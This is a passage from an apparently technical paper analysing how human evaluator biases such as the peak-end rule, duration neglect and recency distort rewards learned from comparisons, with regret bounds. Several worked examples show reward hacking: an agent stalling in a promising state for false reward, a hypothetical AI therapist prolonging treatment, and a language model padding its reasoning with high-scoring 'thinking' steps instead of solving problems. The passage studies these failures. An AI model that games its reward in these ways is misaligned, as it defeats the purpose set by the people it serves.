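Suppose clips have two steps, and each step is a sprint worth 0.5, a glide worth 0.3 or a stall worth 0, all equally likely and independent. The evaluator scores a clip by its best step. A clip with a sprint scores 0.5. If a given step is a glide, the other is equally likely to be a stall, a glide or a sprint, so the average score is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.37. If a given step is a stall, the average is about 0.27.

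These averages determine the least-squares fit. With the stall set to 0, a glide gets 0.10 and a sprint 0.23. Two glides then total 0.20, less than the 0.23 for a sprint and a stall, although their true total is higher (0.6 versus 0.5).

The general rule comes from statistics, where it is called the Hájek projection. Peng, Coleman and Mentch (2019), in *Asymptotic Distributions and Rates of Convergence for Random Forests via Generalized U-statistics*, use it to study a prediction method that averages many decision trees. For independent steps, the sum of single-step terms closest to a score U is

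E(U | step 1) + … + E(U | step H) − (H − 1) · E(U).

The remainder of U is uncorrelated with every other sum of this kind, so no other sum is closer to U. The fitted reward of a step is therefore the average score of the clips that contain it, up to a constant.

For the peak, let F(r) be the probability that a random step is worth r or less. Raising a step's reward slightly raises the peak by the same amount if the step is already the best in its clip, and otherwise does nothing. A step worth r is the best if the other H − 1 steps are all worth less, so

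slope of the fitted reward at r = F(r)^(H−1).

If step rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and clips have ten steps, the fitted reward has slope r⁹ and equals r¹⁰/10 plus a constant. The fitted gap between steps worth 0 and 0.5 is about a thousandth of the fitted gap between steps worth 0.5 and 1, although the true gaps are equal. Ignoring the constant, a clip with ten steps of 0.6 has a fitted total of 0.006 and a clip with one step of 1 and nine of 0.4 has 0.100, although their true totals are 6 and 4.6.

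The peak-end rule does less damage. If the reward can't depend on position and the order is random, the last step's half of the score spreads evenly over all ten steps, which gives

r̂ = (r¹⁰ + r) / 20

plus a constant. The slope now never falls below 1/20, so differences between ordinary steps survive. Ten steps of 0.6 total 0.303, ahead of 0.280 for the clip with one outstanding step, so the ranking is right again.

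The table compares the rules, including the mixture fitted earlier to the happiness data (68% mean, 21% peak and 11% end). The last column gives the reward each of ten equal steps would need to match one step with reward 1 and nine with reward 0.4.

| Evaluation rule | Fitted reward, up to a constant | Gap from 0 to 0.5, relative to gap from 0.5 to 1 | Steady reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | r | 1 | 0.46 |
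| Happiness mixture | (0.79r + 0.21r¹⁰) / 10 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Peak-end | (r + r¹⁰) / 20 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Peak | r¹⁰ / 10 | 0.001 | 0.79 |

With the mixture, the error is small enough to matter only in close comparisons. The repair also depends on the model having no information about a step's position. If the state includes a clock, the model assigns the whole end term to the last step, which gets r¹⁰/20 + r/2. The other nine steps get only r¹⁰/20, which is as flat at low r as the reward learned from a pure peak evaluator.

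More data won't correct the distortion, because the distorted reward predicts the choices better than the true one. When rewards are uniformly distributed over H steps, the fitted reward explains (H + 2)/(2H + 1) of the variance in peak scores, while the true reward, optimally rescaled, explains 3/(H + 2). With ten steps, the fitted reward explains 57% and the true reward 25%. With 50 steps, theشares are 51% and 6%.

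The number of steps in these formulas is best read as roughly the number of independent rewards in a clip, which is usually smaller than the number of frames because neighbouring video frames look much alike. If a 50-step clip consists of ten stretches of five identical steps, its peak is the best of ten independent values, so the fitted reward has the ten-step shape. If every step in a clip has the same reward, the peak equals the mean and there is no distortion. A reward that takes only two values is also undistorted, apart from scale and an added constant, because there is only one gap to stretch.

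The distortion also changes as the policy improves. Suppose early clips have step rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, and later ones from 0.5 to 1.5. In a fit to the early clips, the learned reward for a step worth 0.8 is 0.010 higher than for one worth 0.6. In a fit to the later clips, the difference is only about 0.0000006, because both steps are now so unlikely to be the best in their clip that the data barely distinguish them.

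If bad moments can also be peaks, the fitted reward is flat in the middle and steep at both ends. For ten-step clips with true rewards spread evenly from −1 to 1, a step with true reward r gets a fitted reward of r·|r|⁹. One step worth −1 then cancels 1,024 steps worth 0.5, when it should cancel two. A robot trained on this reward would give up a great deal of ordinary good work to avoid a small risk of a disaster.

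Other ways of dividing a clip's score among its steps give the same curve. Bewley and Lecue estimate a score for each clip, credit each step with an equal share, and average the shares for each kind of step. If the steps are independent, that average is the mean score of clips containing that kind of step, divided by H.

Some methods learn from one numerical score per episode instead of comparisons. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) describes a common assumption in this setting, that an episode's score is approximately the sum of its underlying step rewards. If the score is actually a peak and the learner minimises squared error, the slope formula applies without the weak-preference approximation.

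A sum of rewards can match the peak exactly if the state records the best reward so far in the clip. Each step then earns the amount by which it exceeds that record, and these amounts add up to the peak. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) treats peak-end judgements as rewards that depend on such hidden information. Its example is a holiday-planning agent that learns from customers' star ratings. An ordinary state can contain a partial record by accident, as when a spill leaves a puddle that stays in view.

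### Mild pain with a positive reward

Endings can reverse the sign of a reward. For example, a peak-end evaluator might watch severe pain, worth −8 a step, that is sometimes followed by milder pain, worth −4.

| Clip | True sum | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|
| −8, −8 | −16 | −8 |
| −8, −8, −4 | −20 | −6 |
| −8, −8, −4, −4 | −24 | −6 |

The first two clips differ by only one mild step, and the evaluator scores the longer clip 2 points higher. A summed-reward model can match that difference only by giving the mild step a reward of +2. The cold-water experiment had the same structure. In it, 22 of 32 students chose the longer trial, so a summed-reward model fitted to their choices would give the extra half-minute of discomfort a reward of log(22/10) = +0.79.

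The third clip spoils the exact fit. A second mild step adds nothing to the score, so its reward should be 0, but the model has to give both mild steps the same reward. If the three clips appear equally often, least squares settles on +1, and the exact logistic fit is about +0.9. If clips with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k mild steps appear equally often, the least-squares value of a mild step is

12 / ((k + 1)(k + 2)).

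The value is 2 for k = 1, 1 for k = 2 and 0.09 for k = 10. Longer endings bring it closer to 0, but it stays positive and never reaches −4. A robot trained on this reward would therefore have an incentive to keep dribbling coffee after a bad spill.

The mild step gets a positive reward even if it doesn't always come last. If the steps −8, −8 and −4 appear in random order, the evaluator gives a score of −6 a third of the time and −8 otherwise. The average is still 0.67 above the score for two severe steps alone.

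The same error should occur in reverse for pleasant experiences. An experience with two steps worth 8 each scores 8. Adding a step worth 4 lowers the score to 6, so the fit gives that good step a reward of −2. Mah's experiments with gifts found no such effect in people, so the error may be rarer in practice for pleasant experiences.

The fit in the table still ranks the two kinds of pain correctly, but it puts the zero point of the scale in the wrong place. If the clips also vary in how many severe steps they contain, clips with one severe step and clips with two both score −8. This suggests a reward of 0 for severe pain, which is still below the positive reward for mild pain.

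### The wrong zero point

Duration neglect alone is enough to lose the zero point. Suppose an evaluator judges five steps worth 1 each to be as good as ten such steps. A summed-reward model can fit this judgment only if 5r̂ = 10r̂, so r̂ = 0. An agent trained on this reward gets the same learned return whether it continues or stops, although each further step is actually worth 1. Steps worth −1 would also get r̂ = 0 if they were the only kind in the data.

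When the data contain a mixture of steps, the fit uses their average as its zero. Suppose the evaluator judges by the mean, the steps are independent with average reward μ, and clips vary in length n for reasons unrelated to their quality. Write the fitted reward as a fixed amount c per step plus b times the step's deviation from μ:

r̂ = c + b(r − μ).

The evaluator's score is μ plus the sum of the deviations divided by n. The μ is the same for clips of every length, so any c other than 0 would add an error that grows with length. The best b minimises the average of n(1/n − b)², which gives b = 1/n̄, where n̄ is the average length. The fitted reward is therefore

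r̂ = (r − μ) / n̄.

If the steps are in random order and the reward can't depend on position, an evaluator who judges only by endings leads to the same fit, because each step is equally likely to be last.

In the cup example, the direct trip is worth 3, reaching the tray 1, each wait there −1 and delivery from the tray 4. If a clumsy robot produced clips with an average step reward of −2, subtracting that average would make each wait worth +1 before rescaling, and a robot that doesn't discount future rewards would wait forever. If a skilled robot's clips averaged 2.5, the tray route would total 0 and the direct route 0.5, so the robot would take the direct route. Both robots would miss the best policy, which is to use the tray without waiting. Real clips from this task wouldn't have independent steps, but the example shows how the quality of past behaviour can determine when a robot stops.

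If evaluators neglect duration, comparing clips of different lengths therefore gives the wrong constant. Padding clips with blank steps doesn't help either. If an evaluator judges one step worth 1 followed by two blank steps to be as good as three steps worth 1, the model must satisfy r̂ = 3r̂, which again gives 0.

Even a little attention to duration helps a lot, because sums are much larger than means. Suppose the evaluator's score is λ times the sum plus 1 − λ times the mean. The fitted reward is then 0 for a step worth

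(1 − λ)μ / (λn̄ + 1 − λ)

instead of μ. With clips averaging ten steps, a weight of λ = 0.1 on the sum cuts the error in the zero point from μ to 0.47μ, and λ = 0.5 cuts it to 0.09μ. The meta-analysis by Alaybek and colleagues found essentially no effect of duration, though, so it would be risky to count on this correction.

An error in the level matters because sums grow with the number of steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports a related failure in language models trained with a score for each step of their written reasoning. When training added up the scores, the model learned to write only "thinking" steps, which scored well, without solving the problem. Using the lowest remaining step score instead of the sum kept the values from growing with length. This failure came from how training combined the scores, not from human duration neglect, but it shows how summing can reward an agent for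 taking more steps.

### Good endings and good prospects

People may prefer a clip that ends well because of what they expect to happen next. Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return models this by adding the value of the final state, V(s_end), to the summed reward. This preference can look like an end bias in the data, but it often does not harm the fitted reward.

If two clips start in the same state s_0, subtracting V(s_0) from both scores doesn't change the comparison. A summed-reward model can therefore reproduce every choice with

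r̂ = r + V(s′) − V(s),

which is potential shaping with V as the potential. It leaves the best policy unchanged if V is 0 in terminal states.

When the clips start in different states, the shaped reward subtracts a different V(s_0) from each, so the summed model generally can't match the choice probabilities. Marklund and Van Roy point out that this mismatch makes the learned reward depend on which pairs people see.

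Suppose that at each step a robot either moves a cup between the counter and the tray or leaves it where it is. No step has any true reward, but evaluators expect 1.2 points more from a cup on the tray, which is closer to the table. Each clip has two steps, and all possible sequences are equally common.

| Step | True reward | Fitted, compared clips share a start | Fitted, starts vary |
|---|---|---|---|
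| Leave the cup on the counter | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Counter to tray | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Tray to counter | 0 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Leave the cup on the tray | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The numbers are again fixed only up to a constant. With shared starts, the robot gains once by moving the cup to the tray and gains nothing by leaving it there. With varying starts, leaving the cup on the tray earns 0.4 more per step than leaving it on the counter, so the robot can keep collecting reward for good prospects without ever fulfilling them. The least-squares fit in the last column explains only two thirds of the variance in the evaluators' scores.

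Even when two clips start in the same state, the model must be able to use the next state, because the shaping term contains V(s′). Marklund and Van Roy give an example with two actions from the same state, worth 0 and 0.5. If the worse action leads to a state with a value of 1 and the better one to a state with a value of −1, the worse action's clip scores 1 and the better one's scores −0.5. The evaluator then chooses the worse action's clip 82% of the time. If such pairs are common enough in the data, a model whose reward depends only on the current state and action will rank the actions incorrectly.

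Very short clips cause another problem, because comparing single steps from the same state doesn't show how much to subtract for leaving it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a reward that depends only on the robot's current state, so it can add the value of the state the robot enters, V(s′), but can't subtract the value of the state it left, V(s). They prove that if these one-step comparisons connect all the states, the fitted reward is the value function plus a constant.

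The example has three states. The agent usually stays in the first for a long time, then passes through the second, which gives a reward of −1, to the third, which gives a large reward M, and returns to the first. With M = 100 and a one-in-ten chance per step of leaving the first state, the values of the three states are 0, 82.5 and 91.75, up to a constant. An agent that treats these values as rewards stays in the second state forever. It earns −1 per step, the worst possible average, although it could have earned 8.25.

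Marklund and colleagues connect this to an earlier experiment on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung of a ladder instead of going to the key. Longer clips mix reward and value instead of replacing one with the other, but even a slight mixture produces the worst policy in their example when M is large and leaving the first state is rare.

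The regret model of Knox and colleagues avoids the problem with varying starts. When outcomes are deterministic, it scores a clip by

R(σ) + V(s_end) − V(s_0),

with V the best achievable return, so the score already subtracts the starting value.

In the delivery game, Knox and colleagues tested this model on 1,812 choices by 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for the plain sum and 0.69 for guessing. When pairs of clips had the same difference in summed reward, people tended to favour the clip whose state value improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3 in both groups tested. Knox and colleagues didn't test an end rule, but a liking for good last steps probably explains little of this pattern, because most moves lose a point or two wherever the vehicle is.

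The models differ in which future they assume people imagine. Knox and colleagues assume people imagine the best possible continuation, while Assmus and colleagues assume they expect the policy in the clip to continue. Marklund and Van Roy allow any belief, including a wrong one. This makes no difference for shaping, because any function of the state can serve as the potential. But it matters if people judge an action by where they wrongly think it leads and ignore where it actually led. In the treasure-hunt example, someone who believes the grid wraps around would credit a robot for driving into the left wall, and the robot would learn to do so from the resulting reward.

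In one version of the method, Wang also uses the peak-end rule to assume that the value a person sees in a robot's movement rises to a peak and then falls until they step in to correct it. The algorithm alternates between estimating where the peak was and fitting a value function that ranks moments according to that rise and fall. Because the peak is a turning point within the movement, the step rewards don't have to sum to it.

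Besides the cup left half over the table's edge, another test could separate an end bias from concern about what happens after the clip. A person compares two clips that have the same step rewards in a different order and finish with the cup in the same place. The robot spills some coffee in the middle of one clip and at the end of the other. The final states are equally valuable, so only an end bias would favour the clip with the earlier spill.

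An end bias can act as potential shaping when a step's reward depends only on the state it leads to. Extra weight on the last step is then a bonus for the final state, which amounts to shaping if the clips being compared start in the same state. This is harmless while clips end in the middle of a task, but in a complete episode the bonus goes to a terminal state, where the potential should be 0. Suppose one plan earns 3 points and then finishes with a step worth 2, while another earns nothing until a final step worth 4. The first plan is better by 5 to 4, but an evaluator who counts the last step twice scores them 7 and 8, and a robot trained on those scores learns the second plan.

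## Whether the learned policy stays near-optimal

Distorted rewards matter only through their effect on the learned policy. The robot lost 0.1 points by preferring a sprint and a stall to two glides, but a misplaced zero point could keep it waiting at the tray forever. The same inequality applies to both cases.

### From reward error to policy regret

Write J(π) for the true expected return of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for its expected return under the fitted reward. Suppose there are numbers a > 0 and b such that, for every policy,

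|Ĵ(π) − (a·J(π) + b)| ≤ ε.

The fitted return is then a rescaled and shifted copy of the true one, give or take ε. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the fitted reward. Then

a·J(π*) + b ≤ Ĵ(π*) + ε ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + ε ≤ a·J(π̂) + b + 2ε,

where the middle step holds because π̂ maximises Ĵ. Subtracting b and dividing by a gives a bound on the policy regret:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2ε/a.

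The bound can't be improved in general. Consider the case where one policy is 2ε/a worse than the best. If the error lowers the best policy's fitted return by ε and raises the worse policy's by ε, the two have the same fitted return, so training could choose either. If training stops η short of the highest fitted return, the bound grows by η/a.

To get ε from errors in single steps, we can follow Skalse and Abate and write the expected return as a sum of step rewards weighted by the policy's *occupancy measure*, which is the average number of times the policy takes each step in an episode. In episodes of H steps, these weights add up to H. So if r̂ − a·r stays within a band of width w, the fitted return stays within Hw/2 of a times the true return plus a constant, and the regret is at most Hw/a.

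For example, the fit to a peak evaluator assigned rewards of 0.23, 0.10 and 0 to steps worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0. With a = 0.467, the differences r̂ − a·r are 0, −0.04 and 0, so the band has width 0.04. Over two steps, the regret is therefore at most 2 × 0.04 / 0.467 = 0.17, and the actual loss is 0.1.

Episodes of varying length are more dangerous. If the fitted reward is off by a constant k at every step, the error in an episode's return is k times its length. With lengths between n_min and n_max, the regret can be as large as

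|k| · (n_max − n_min) / a.

In the cup example, data from a clumsy robot gave k = 2 before rescaling. If the software ends episodes after 20 steps, the bound on the loss is 38 points, and a robot that waits until the last possible moment to deliver loses 18 points. Without a cut-off, the loss is unlimited.

### Why a good fit to the comparisons is not enough

The inequality requires a small error for every policy, but training only checks predictions on the segments people compared. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that accurate predictions on such comparisons don't guarantee a near-optimal policy, even when the evaluator follows the assumed model exactly. The simplest setting has one decision at a time and a reward that is linear in d known features. With n comparisons, the maximum-likelihood fit's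 error on the kind of comparisons in the data shrinks roughly as √(d/n). But in some problems, always taking the action with the highest fitted reward earns at least 0.1 less on average than the optimal policy, however large n is.

For example, suppose 9,999 comparisons are between actions A and B, and one is between A and C, whose true reward is 1 point lower than A's. C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it does, maximum likelihood gives C the highest reward the method allows, so the robot always chooses C, even though the average fit is almost perfect. With a million comparisons, the chance of this mistake would still be 27% if C appeared only once.

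Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to have the robot rank options by a pessimistic estimate of their reward, which is lower for options that are rare in the data. With this estimate, the loss shrinks at about the same √(d/n) rate for both single decisions and sequences, if the data cover the good options well enough.

When the evaluator doesn't judge by the sum of rewards, errors remain even with unlimited data, and coverage determines how much they can grow. Suppose r̂ differs from a·r, up to a constant, by an average of e per step in the data. A policy that takes each step at most C times as often as it appears in the data has an average error of at most Ce per step. If both π* and π̂ satisfy this limit, the regret is at most 2CHe/a in episodes of H steps. The limit is hard to guarantee for π̂, because training selects policies with high fitted returns and so tends to favor steps that r̂ overvalues.

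Pessimism removes the need to cover π̂ when the only problem is limited data. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that its algorithm can compete with any target policy that the data cover. Ren and Xie give an explicit rate for comparisons of whole H-step episodes with step rewards between 0 and 1. Apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the choice model, the regret is at most of order

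H² · √(C/n),

where C now refers only to the best policy. Doubling the length of the episodes therefore multiplies the data needed for the same regret by 16. For numerical scores of whole episodes, they prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth.

These guarantees assume that the evaluator judges a clip by summing the rewards of its steps. Pessimism protects against reward errors on steps that are rare in the data, but it doesn't help when a step appears in thousands of clips and gets the wrong reward because people judged those clips by their endings.

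### When no step is worth less than zero

Some guarantees need no assumption about the data. Suppose the robot maximises the evaluator's own expected score, as it would with position weights and a clock in the state, where the fitted reward is simply w_t·r. Suppose also that every step reward is zero or positive and every episode has H steps. If all the weights lie between w_min and w_max, then in every episode

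w_min × sum ≤ score ≤ w_max × sum.

The chosen policy has at least as high an expected score as the best policy, so

J(π̂) ≥ score(π̂)/w_max ≥ score(π*)/w_max ≥ (w_min/w_max) · J(π*).

The same argument works for a peak, because the sum is between one and H times the best step's reward. For each rule, the table gives the guaranteed share of the best return and a pair of plans that comes close to this limit.

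| Evaluation rule | Guaranteed share | Plan with the higher sum | Plan with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position weights | w_min/w_max | 4 at a step with the lowest weight, 0.5 | 1.01 at a step with the highest weight, 2 |
| Peak | 1/H | 1 at every step | 1.01 at one step, 0 elsewhere |
| Peak-end | 1/(2(H − 1)) | 1 at every step except the last, which earns 0 | 0.51 at the last step, 0 elsewhere |
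| End | 0 | 100 at every step except the last, which earns 0 | 0.01 at the last step, 0 elsewhere |
| Mean, with varying lengths | n_min/n_max | 1 at each of n_max steps | 1.01 at each of n_min steps |

Lim and colleagues fitted position weights of 0.22 to 0.28 to ratings of four pictures. A policy learned with these weights is guaranteed at least 79% of the best return. With the recency weights of *B-Pref* (γ = 0.9, 50 steps), the guarantee falls to 0.6%. If an evaluator judges only by endings, there is no guarantee, because the earlier steps can be worth any amount.

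Peak-end has a weaker guarantee than the peak alone, although its fitted reward was less distorted. In the worst case, a long, good episode with a worthless last step scores only half its peak.

Over 50 steps, a robot that maximises even the milder mixture from the happiness data (68% mean, 21% peak and 11% end) can earn a small fraction of the best return. An episode that earns 0.33 at every step has a sum of 16.5 and a score of 0.33. An episode that earns nothing until a last step worth 1 has a sum of 1 and a score of 0.334. A robot choosing between them by score picks the second and gets 6% of the best return. Over 50 steps it is guaranteed at least about 5%, because the mixed score always lies between 0.0178 and 0.3336 times the sum.

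Negative rewards break all of these guarantees. If an evaluator weights the first reward by 1 and the second by 2, a plan that earns 3 and then 0 scores 3. A plan that earns −10 and then 9 scores 8, though its sum is −1. Multiplying both rewards in the second plan by 1,000 raises its score to 8,000 and lowers its sum to −1,000. A peak evaluator prefers a plan with one step worth 1.01 and nine worth −1, which sum to −7.99, to a plan with ten steps worth 1, which sum to 10. This is true even if bad moments can count as peaks, since 1.01 is still the value furthest from zero.

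If all episodes have the same length, part of the guarantee still holds for position weights and for a peak defined as the best moment. Subtracting the lowest possible reward, r_min, from every step makes all rewards non-negative without changing how either rule ranks policies. The guaranteed share then applies to the amount by which a return exceeds H·r_min. In the two-step example, the lowest reward is −10, so returns are measured from −20. The best plan's return is 23 above that level and the chosen plan's is 19 above it, well over the guaranteed half. If lengths vary, the subtraction changes the ranking and the argument fails.

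A sum fitted to peak judgements adds an error of its own. Suppose the fitted return stays within ε of a shifted copy of the expected peak score, scaled by k. The basic inequality then shows that the chosen policy's peak score is at most 2ε/k below the best one, so with non-negative rewards

J(π̂) ≥ J(π*)/H − 2ε/k.

This projection error can remove the guarantee when outcomes are random. In ten-step clips with independent, evenly spread rewards, the fitted reward was r¹⁰/10. A robot trained on it would choose a 1% chance of a single step worth 1, and otherwise nothing, over ten certain steps worth 0.5 each, because the expected fitted return is slightly higher (0.001 against 0.00098). The true expected returns are 0.01 and 5, so the robot keeps only 0.2% of the best return. A robot that maximised the expected peak itself would keep at least 10%, and would take the certain steps here.

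### Tasks that tolerate the bias

In some tasks, the evaluation rule has little effect on which policy is preferred. Suppose the only reward in an episode is 1 if the last step succeeds and 0 otherwise. The episode's sum, peak, end and peak-end score then all equal 1 on success and 0 on failure. If episodes have equal length, the mean and any position weights with a positive weight on the last step just multiply this score by a positive constant. Every such evaluator prefers the policy most likely to succeed, so the regret is zero. The summed-reward model can also fit comparisons of whole episodes exactly.

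If trajectories vary in length, the mean and primacy weights reward speed as well as success. Under the mean, a 60% chance of success in two steps scores 0.30, higher than certain success in four steps, which scores 0.25. Certain success would score higher under the sum, peak and end rules.

The agreement between rules doesn't make such tasks easy to learn. Under Ren and Xie's all-success rule, where one failed step spoils an H-step episode, every algorithm that sees only the results of n episodes has an expected loss of at least

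(1/4) · (1 − n · 2^(1−H))

in some task of this kind. With 20 steps, a quarter of a million episodes still leave an expected loss of more than an eighth of the value of success. The obstacle here is the lack of information in each result, whatever rule people use.

A small bonus for endings is also tolerable, even with negative rewards. Suppose the robot maximises the sum plus λ times the last reward, and all step rewards lie in a range of width B. The bonus then differs between policies by at most λB, so the basic inequality holds with a = 1 and ε = λB/2, and

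policy regret ≤ λB.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of steps. It is tight, since a plan with the best possible ending can tie with one with the worst possible ending whose sum is λB higher. If λ = 0.5 and rewards range from −2 to 3, so B = 5, the robot loses at most 2.5 points, whether the episode has 5 steps or 5,000.

But λ grows with episode length for people who partly average. In the happiness mixture, the ending has 0.11/0.68 = 0.16 times the weight of the whole mean, so λ is 0.16H relative to an ordinary step, or about 8 over 50 steps. If the peak is included, the same argument limits the regret to 0.32/0.68 = 47% of H·B, the largest possible difference between two returns, and longer episodes don't reduce that fraction.

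### General theorems on wrong human models

The bounds so far depend on particular rules. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the model of human behaviour is slightly wrong in any way. Their learner infers reward parameters θ from demonstrations by maximum likelihood.

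Their first theorem is discouraging. For any task with continuous actions, any finite set of demonstrations and any assumed model, the inferred θ can be far from the true one even if the demonstrator's behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and the observed actions are the demonstrator's most likely ones. The theorem gives a lower bound on the squared error of half the largest squared distance between two candidate values. That constant seems too high, because if the candidates form an interval and the inferred value is at its midpoint, the squared error can't exceed a quarter of the interval's squared length. Even with a smaller constant, the error can still be large, and it is unbounded if the set of candidates is unbounded.

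In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the reward is higher for numbers near 1 if θ is near 1 and for numbers near 0 if θ is near 0. The learner sees the person choose 1 and infers θ ≈ 1, but this person has θ ≈ 0 and absurdly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The general proof similarly adds probability around exactly the actions in the data. Hong and colleagues call this adversarial and unlikely in practice. Recency and peak-end judgements are very different because they apply to all clips, not just those in the dataset.

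Their other main theorem is more hopeful. It assumes *strong log-concavity*, which means that the log-probability of each action, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Let D be the average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's prediction under the true reward. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · D.

A better model of people therefore guarantees a tighter bound on the error. But the assumption can fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where moving up is best if θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between.

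For a demonstrator who discounts the future by γ* when the model assumes γ̃, they show that

D ≤ 2 · (number of actions) · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute size. With four actions and R_max = 1, discount factors of 0.50 and 0.51 give a limit of 0.33. Factors of 0.98 and 0.99 give 400, which is too large to be useful.

A similar bound holds for comparisons, and it needs no assumption about the evaluator. The summed-reward model's loss is convex in the step rewards. Suppose it has a curvature of at least c in every direction that the data reveal, and that the hidden directions are harmless. With unlimited data, r̂ minimises the average divergence D from the evaluator's choices, so the divergence at any other reward, such as a·r, is higher by at least (c/2)·‖r̂ − a·r‖². Therefore

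‖r̂ − a·r‖² ≤ (2/c) · D(a·r),

and in episodes of H steps the basic inequality gives

policy regret ≤ (2H/a) · √(2D(a·r)/c).

The regret bound applies whether people judge by peaks, endings or any other rule, but it can be very loose. In the example with sprints, glides and stalls, c is about 1/3 and D is about 0.002, so the bound is about 1, the full range of two-step returns. The actual loss was 0.1. The bound guarantees low regret only if the divergence in the choices is very small compared with the curvature.

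### Objections to the distance and the assumptions

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to three parts of this analysis. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. They leave open whether strong log-concavity normally holds. They also measure error by the distance between parameters, which can be misleading. For example, a reward R and the same reward multiplied by a million rank all policies identically but are far apart. If ε is tiny, εR and −εR are close together but rank all policies in opposite order.

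Hong and colleagues justify their choice of distance by arguing that one can't bound the loss in performance without knowing the environment. People learn rewards partly to use them in new environments, and some environments can amplify any small disagreement between two rewards.

If every step reward is within δ of the true one, the regret over H steps is at most 2Hδ, so a small distance limits the absolute loss when H is known. In the case of εR and −εR, this loss is small but may be all the reward there was to gain. A large distance may also do no harm, as with the multiplied reward.

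Skalse and Abate use a distance designed to avoid both problems. It first replaces each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and by shifts between possible next states that leave the expected reward unchanged. It then rescales both results to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. A reward is at distance 0 from the same reward multiplied by a million, and at distance 1 from its negative. *STARC* (2023) shows that distances of this type bound worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance is necessary and sufficient for two rewards to rank policies similarly.

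By this measure, the standard models of demonstrators are fragile. In any model where behaviour changes continuously with the reward, almost opposite rewards can produce almost identical policies. This can happen because a large reward may consist almost entirely of potential shaping, which affects no decision. The tiny remainder then determines the ranking of policies, but reversing it hardly changes the behaviour.

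Their result on discount factors, that even the slightest error rules out any guarantee below a distance of 0.5, seems to contradict the bound of Hong and colleagues, which shrinks as the error does. The difference comes from the rewards each side allows. Skalse and Abate allow arbitrarily large potentials, whereas Hong and colleagues limit the rewards and assume that the data determine them. If the potential never exceeds P in size, shaping with γ instead of γ′ leaves an error of at most |γ − γ′|·P per step. Over H steps, the regret is then at most

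2H · |γ − γ′| · P.

With H = 50, P = 10 and an error of 0.01, that is 10 points. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid their negative results, provided the set still contains the true reward. For recency and primacy, limits on the size of the learned rewards therefore have a purpose beyond technical convenience.

### A little value mixed into the reward

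An error that looks helpful can still produce the worst possible policy. Marklund and colleagues study learned rewards that partly credit a state for what it leads to. They say that r̂ *conflates* reward and value if, apart from a positive scale factor and an added constant, it equals

(1 − β) · r + β · V*,

where V* is the value of each state under the best policy and β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. The goal in their setting is the highest average reward per step, and rewards depend only on the state.

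In their three-state example, call the states common (worth 0), middle (worth −1) and goal (worth M), and let p be the chance per step of leaving the common state. The earlier result for this example concerned a reward replaced entirely by value. Their theorem on slight conflation says that a degree of at least β is enough to make the agent stay in the middle state forever if

p < β/3 and M > 9/β².

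For β = 0.1, these conditions require p below 1/30 and M above 900.

The conditions are stricter than necessary. Solving the example directly gives a threshold of β = 0.12 for M = 100 and p = 0.1, and 0.0102 for M = 10,000 and p = 0.01. Staying in the middle state earns roughly βM per step in false reward, while completing the trip earns roughly pM, so the agent stalls once β is slightly above p. Van Roy (2025) makes the same point in *Reward Learning* with a reward that is correct everywhere except in the middle state, where it is M/20. If reaching the goal takes long enough, the agent prefers to collect M/20 at every step.

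Marklund and colleagues expect the problem wherever the agent can rarely revisit highly rewarded states but can easily stay in promising ones that earn little. Their example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If it earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, it might repeat that exercise indefinitely and never cure the patient, since a cure would end the reward. They add that rewards learned in practice are unlikely to match their definition exactly.

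Recency bias might cause the same mixing, because it gives a step credit for what comes next. We can test this with the equation for two-step clips. Suppose the clips come from the best policy in the three-state example, with M = 100 and p = 0.1, and the choices are noisy enough for the least-squares approximation. If the evaluator weights the second step 1.5 times as much as the first (δ = 0.2), the fit is as follows.

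| State | True reward | Value V* | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Middle | −1 | 82.5 | 12.5 |
| Goal | 100 | 91.75 | 93.7 |

This meets the definition, with β = 0.18. Completing the trip still averages 8.25 per step under the fitted reward, but staying in the middle state now earns 12.5. An agent trained on this reward stays there and gives up 9.25 points of true reward per step. A weight ratio of 1.32 would be enough to cause this. With M = 10,000 and p = 0.01, the ratio only has to exceed 1.03, and the recency weights in *B-Pref* have a ratio of 1.11 between neighbouring steps. Primacy makes the middle state look worse, so it leaves the best policy unchanged here.

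Three states are a weak test, though, because almost any reward for three states is some combination of r, V* and a constant. A regular round of five steps, worth 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, is more demanding. The value rises evenly from one step to the next, as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so a conflated reward would have to rise evenly over the first four steps. The recency fit instead gives

−5δ, 5δ, −5δ, 5δ and 5.

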